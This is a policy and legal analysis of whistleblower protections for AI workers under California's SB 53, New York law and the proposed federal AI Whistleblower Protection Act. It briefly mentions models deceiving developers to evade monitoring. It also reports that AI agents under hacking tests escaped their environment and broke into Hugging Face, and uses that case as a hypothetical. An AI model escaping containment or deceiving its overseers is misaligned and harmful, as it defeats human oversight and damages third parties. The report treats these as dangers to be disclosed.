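None of this shows that Ozoma or Earthseed helped draft SB 53, and the bill's wording suggests that it was modeled on Labor Code 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53's central rule closely follows that statute, including the phrase about employers "making, adopting, or enforcing" a rule or policy, but it also covers contracts. The bill does not use SB 331's most distinctive provisions, such as the sentence that employers must put in their agreements or the five business days to consult a lawyer.

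### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53, enacted as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are classed as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

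The new protection applies only to a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests whether models can help design pathogens, but not a salesperson who happens to hear that the tests went badly. Whether it covers an engineer who trains the models is less certain, because the act does not specify how much of a person's job must involve these risks.

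A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to identify a broken law. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model doing one of three things:

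- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude many serious harms. A chatbot that damaged the mental health of thousands of users in separate conversations would not qualify, because the injuries would not come from a single incident. The act also excludes dangers from information that is publicly available in a similar form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

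The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list excludes journalists, independent safety organizations, the public, and California's Office of Emergency Services. The same act has that office collect reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but a covered employee who used its public reporting channel might have to rely for protection on the general whistleblower statute, which requires a suspected breach of law.

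### When a broken safety promise is unlawful

A covered employee can also report violations of SB 53's safety and transparency duties, which could matter to far more workers than the rule on catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They also may not make materially false statements about the framework or those risks.

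If OpenAI promised certain tests in its framework and then skipped them, it would have broken the law, and an engineer who knew this would not have to argue only that the product was dangerous. The engineer's job title would not matter, because SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it doesn't cover to report violations under Labor Code 1102.5.

SB 331 might then prevent OpenAI from using an exit agreement to stop the engineer from speaking publicly, because the law does not limit disclosures to a list of permitted recipients. A court would have to decide whether breaking a safety framework is an unlawful act "in the workplace," and how far OpenAI could still protect confidential details. If the engineer won on those points, SB 331, which Earthseed sponsored, would give AI workers a freedom to speak that SB 53 alone does not.

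### Contracts, internal reports and remedies

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It also bans contracts that block reports protected by Labor Code 1102.5. But OpenAI's 2024 exit release might have complied with these rules, since it allowed workers to give information to state and federal agencies. SB 53 does not prohibit a lifelong ban on public criticism. It would prohibit an equity clawback only if the developer threatened it to prevent a protected report or carried it out to punish one. The act also does not mention former employees, so they may struggle to rely on it.

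Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The developer must update the employee each month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This meets only part of the request in the Right to Warn letter, because the reports stay inside the company.

An employee can use the internal channel with a good-faith belief in the danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who was sincere but careless could therefore be entitled to file a report and still lose a retaliation lawsuit if the company identified and fired them.

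An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard helps workers because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A judge can order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees, and can issue a temporary order against the developer after considering whether the alleged retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. That order stays in force during an appeal.

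The act does not list lost pay or permanent reinstatement among its remedies, although workers can also seek remedies under other California laws. Its fines of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident, but not to retaliation.

Nobody outside the government can yet count how many employees have used the new reporting right, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, with names removed, of the reports the office has reviewed. The attorney general may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but SB 53 sets no deadline for investigating them.

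### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 protected more people for most of its time in the legislature. In July 2025 it covered employees generally, according to an earlier analysis by the same committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025). That version also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organizations that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risks. It let employees report a catastrophic risk without also showing a "specific and substantial danger."

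Wiener amended the bill on September 5, about three weeks before Newsom signed it, to limit the new protection to covered employees, excluding contractors. The committee's staff warned that the whistleblower section would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who are hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers rely on these people to check their work, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to discover a danger.

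The definition of catastrophic risk became broader in one respect and narrower in another. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries fell from more than 100 to more than 50. But the July version had included models that could assist in a cyberattack, and the final act covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped criminals shut down a power grid might now fall outside the definition.

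In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for making fewer workers eligible and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for a law that gives safety staff a right to sue, but it more fairly describes how supporters promoted the bill. According to Wiener's press release, issued after the amendments, SB 53 "protects employees who reveal evidence of critical risk." The release did not mention that most employees would be left out.

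The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thought even the amended bill went too far. They said the state already had strong whistleblower laws and should not write special ones for a single industry. They wanted to protect only reports of illegal conduct, arguing that illegality is a clear standard, whereas researchers may sincerely disagree about what is dangerous.

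Their point about uncertainty is reasonable, and courts will need to interpret the phrase "specific and substantial danger." But the laws they cited leave most of the gap open. One protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, which is little help to someone worried about public safety. Another, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mainly protects reports of fraud. Neither would clearly cover a researcher who warned that a lawful model could help someone make a biological weapon.

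Supporters could answer with the expert group's finding that some risky conduct breaks company policy but no law. Anthropic backed the bill and told legislators that its whistleblower protections were clear. The committee presented the September changes as a response to opponents' concerns but did not explain why protecting an outside auditor would be more burdensome than protecting an employee who does the same work.

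### The safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026

In the month SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She said the accusation was false.

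SB 53 would probably not protect her even if she could prove that OpenAI fired her for opposing the launch. She might have been a covered employee, depending on her duties. But an erotic chatbot does not obviously involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that escapes control, so her objection would not have concerned a catastrophic risk. The launch also would not have violated the act's other rules unless OpenAI had broken its published safety framework or misled people about catastrophic risks.

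Labor Code 1102.5 could help her if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break another law, such as one that protects children from sexual material, and had told a superior that it would.

The two accounts of her firing would matter most if she could first establish that her objection was protected. Under SB 53, for example, if she showed that the objection contributed to her firing, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway.

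### New York's broader law

New York's general whistleblower law would fit a dispute like this better, at least for someone who worked in New York. It applies to every employer, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without requiring a minimum number of deaths. The table compares SB 53 with the text of the New York law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

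| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's Labor Law section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| What may a worker disclose? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's safety and transparency rules | Any suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| To whom? | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain covered colleagues | A supervisor or a public body, including legislators, courts and agencies |
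| Which workers? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual independent contractors |
| What happens to a contract that forbids it? | The developer may not make or enforce it | No rule |
| What can the worker recover? | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages in the worst cases |

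New York's law is weaker on contracts. It also usually protects workers who go to the government only if they first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Workers can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when they reasonably believe the employer would destroy evidence. A judge can also make workers pay the employer's legal fees if their lawsuit had no basis.

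An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also banned retaliation against employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says amendments signed in March 2026 removed this section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says a previous amendment did. The final act has no whistleblower section, but once it takes effect on January 1, 2027, workers will be able to report suspected violations of it under the state's general whistleblower law.

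State officials have nevertheless begun to look for AI whistleblowers. In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. She addressed anyone with inside knowledge and did not name a company, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Two months later she set up a unit to protect New Yorkers from harm caused by AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

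The portal gives workers a place to report concerns but does not change their legal rights. Someone who used it without first telling a supervisor could lose protection against retaliation if the employer identified them and none of the exceptions applied. Anonymity may be their best defense, especially if they work in California for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and cannot rely on New York's employment law.

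## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act proposal, 2025 to 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. The bill would protect AI workers who warn the government about a serious danger, without requiring them to show that anyone broke the law. Because it would apply nationwide, workers' protection would depend less on the state they work in. Congress has not enacted it.

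Grassley sponsored the bill with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

The proposal grew out of the OpenAI dispute. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited his letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's contracts as background when it announced the proposal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) also traces the proposal to the controversy over the exit papers, but does not mention Ozoma or SB 331.

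### What workers could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

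A worker needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these categories. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts have applied that standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A danger that threatened five lives might therefore qualify, though it would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

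Workers could report to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had authority to deal with the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a bank that uses AI to assess loans as well as the company that built the model.

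### Complaints and remedies

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. A worker who won would get their job back with full seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. The bill would not fine the employer.

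The bill allows years for a lawsuit, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower statute that gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. Workers unaware of this earlier deadline could miss it and might never reach court.

### The waiver ban

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter a worker's rights under the bill. Ozoma had campaigned against contracts that let a company sue a former worker for describing wrongdoing, and the bill would stop companies from using them against anyone who made a protected report about AI. The ban would apply in every state, so campaigners would not have to win the same concession from each company. It would also cover reports of dangers that break no law, and unlike SB 331 it makes no exception for negotiated settlements.

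The bill would also ban agreements that require arbitration before a worker can seek relief, so a retaliation claim could end in a public trial. Earthseed's shareholder campaign had counted arbitration agreements as concealment clauses, and OpenAI's 2024 release agreement sent most disputes to arbitration.

These similarities do not show that Earthseed influenced the bill. The waiver ban closely follows a clause that Congress added to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2010, a decade before Ozoma left Pinterest.

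The ban also protects only the rights that the bill creates, which do not include talking to the press. A company could still enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who gave the same information to a newspaper. Ozoma spoke publicly about Pinterest, so a law like this would not have protected her even if it had covered discrimination.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes amendments that would protect public disclosures only when an earlier report had not led to adequate action, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably expected official channels to be futile or to lead to retaliation or concealed evidence. This protection would not cover classified information.

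They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have something like it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what protection an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government would have had.

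Suppose an engineer discovers before the test that the agents could probably reach the open internet, but a manager refuses to delay the test. The engineer tells the FBI, and OpenAI fires the engineer for reporting the problem.

The engineer would probably struggle to find a claim under existing federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most federal laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The engineer might not be able to point to any law that was broken. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming AI behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly.

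Federal contractors may be an exception. Gitau and colleagues cite 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If OpenAI held a contract covered by that statute, the engineer could try to claim its protection. OpenAI would probably reply that the danger was unrelated to the contract.

The engineer would have a much better case under the bill. The FBI is a law enforcement agency, and the warning was about a particular test with a known weakness. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company does not endanger the public. The engineer could answer that many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker inside its systems could do harm well beyond the company.

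The words "failure to appropriately respond" would cause more difficulty. If OpenAI had added some extra monitoring after the engineer warned the manager, it could say it had responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues note that no other federal whistleblower law uses this phrase and that the bill doesn't define it. They fear that an employer could rely on even a cosmetic response, and recommend deleting the phrase.

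They also say it would make the worker prove both the danger and the inadequate response. This seems too pessimistic, because the bill protects a reasonable belief about both. But the engineer would be wise to keep a record of the manager's refusal.

If the engineer gave the same evidence to a journalist instead, the bill would not protect them. OpenAI could fire them for the leak and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, unless some other law prevented it. If the engineer told the FBI first, that report would still be protected, but OpenAI could say it had fired them for talking to the journalist.

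The engineer might reach the public more safely through a member of Congress. The bill would let the engineer report to any member, and it does not restrict what the member does with the information.

### The burden on companies

Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would place very little burden on companies. It would only bar them from punishing people who lawfully disclosed wrongdoing or danger, and would not make them run safety tests, delay a product or file reports. The government could learn about risks that only a model's developers understand. As of June 2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial opposition from industry.

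This argument is persuasive when applied to large AI developers. The burden on other employers is harder to judge because the bill defines AI broadly and covers any federal violation related to its use. A small company that used AI software could face a retaliation suit over an ordinary regulatory complaint.

Bullock and Arnold also point to the SEC, which has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012. But the AI bill offers no rewards, so the SEC's record is weak evidence of how many AI workers would come forward.

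Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a worker might need to describe a model's design to explain why it is dangerous. The bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's law while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

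The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. Federal trade secret law expressly lets people give secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no similar exception for reporting a danger that breaks no law. An employer could argue that a worker who revealed a trade secret to report such a danger acted unlawfully and so was not protected. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the exception to cover reports under the bill.

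Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms, because the danger must be specific. Employers may worry about having to tolerate speculative warnings, and this limit would spare them claims based on vague fears. It would also exclude some of the concerns behind the Right to Warn letter. Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of trust in OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to count as a specific danger.

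### Three gaps in the bill

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to fix three weaknesses. The first is that the waiver ban helps only people who have already spoken. A worker who reads a sweeping NDA may believe it is binding and stay silent, even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues would copy SEC Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI, and ban companies from imposing such agreements.

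California's SB 331 already addresses this problem by requiring employers to state in the contract that workers may discuss unlawful acts. The federal bill has no such requirement. The SEC's experience suggests that a ban would reduce the problem without ending it. The agency brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty, yet companies continue to write these agreements.

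The bill's second weakness is that it covers only people a company pays. AI developers also rely on outside testers, including unpaid academics, and can cut off access for testers who find something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. This would protect an invited tester, but not a researcher who probed a public chatbot without the company's permission.

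The third issue is whether the bill protects a whistleblower's equity. It forbids an employer to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment, and a court might decide that this includes canceling a whistleblower's shares. But the court might also find shares in a private company too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that expressly makes an equity clawback a form of retaliation.

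That sentence alone would not have helped Kokotajlo. The bill protects people whose employers punish them for making a report, but OpenAI put his equity at risk because he refused to sign its exit agreement. He would have needed the first change, the ban on imposing silencing agreements.

Gitau and colleagues identify another pressure that the bill does not address. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job could also mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work while a retaliation complaint is pending.

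### The bill in Congress

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in June 2025 to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, listed the referral as the bill's last action a year after it was introduced.

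In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes as one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential every year. The amendment appears to be number 6115, which the Congressional Record (2026) lists on June 24 among many that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table." Senators could bring it up later, but they had not adopted it.

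Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, but the original bill already covers independent contractors, so the two don't clearly differ on this point. The amendment's main advantage was a better chance of reaching a vote.

Senators were still adding their names to other proposed amendments on July 13, according to the Congressional Record. Sayidali and colleagues regarded the whistleblower amendment as still under consideration on August 20. It is unclear what happened to it after that.

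A separate House proposal for the defense bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. It includes "protected disclosures" but gives few details, according to Brown in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to gather comments before introducing a bill. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the draft would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. If Congress copied SB 53's rule without broadening it, workers in other states would gain a new right, but most AI employees would still not qualify.

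The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Workers could therefore lose protection if the federal rules were weaker than the state rules they displaced. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the draft would pass the House.

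Trahan has also proposed the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding AI containment rules to it, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In September 2026, senators were considering a separate proposal that would require AI companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Merken and Scarcella. At that time, no federal law specifically targeted developers of highly capable AI.

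If Congress passed both containment rules and Grassley's bill, the rules could make the bill's protections easier to use. The engineer in the Hugging Face example could then report that OpenAI was violating federal law, without having to argue over whether the danger was substantial or the company's response appropriate.
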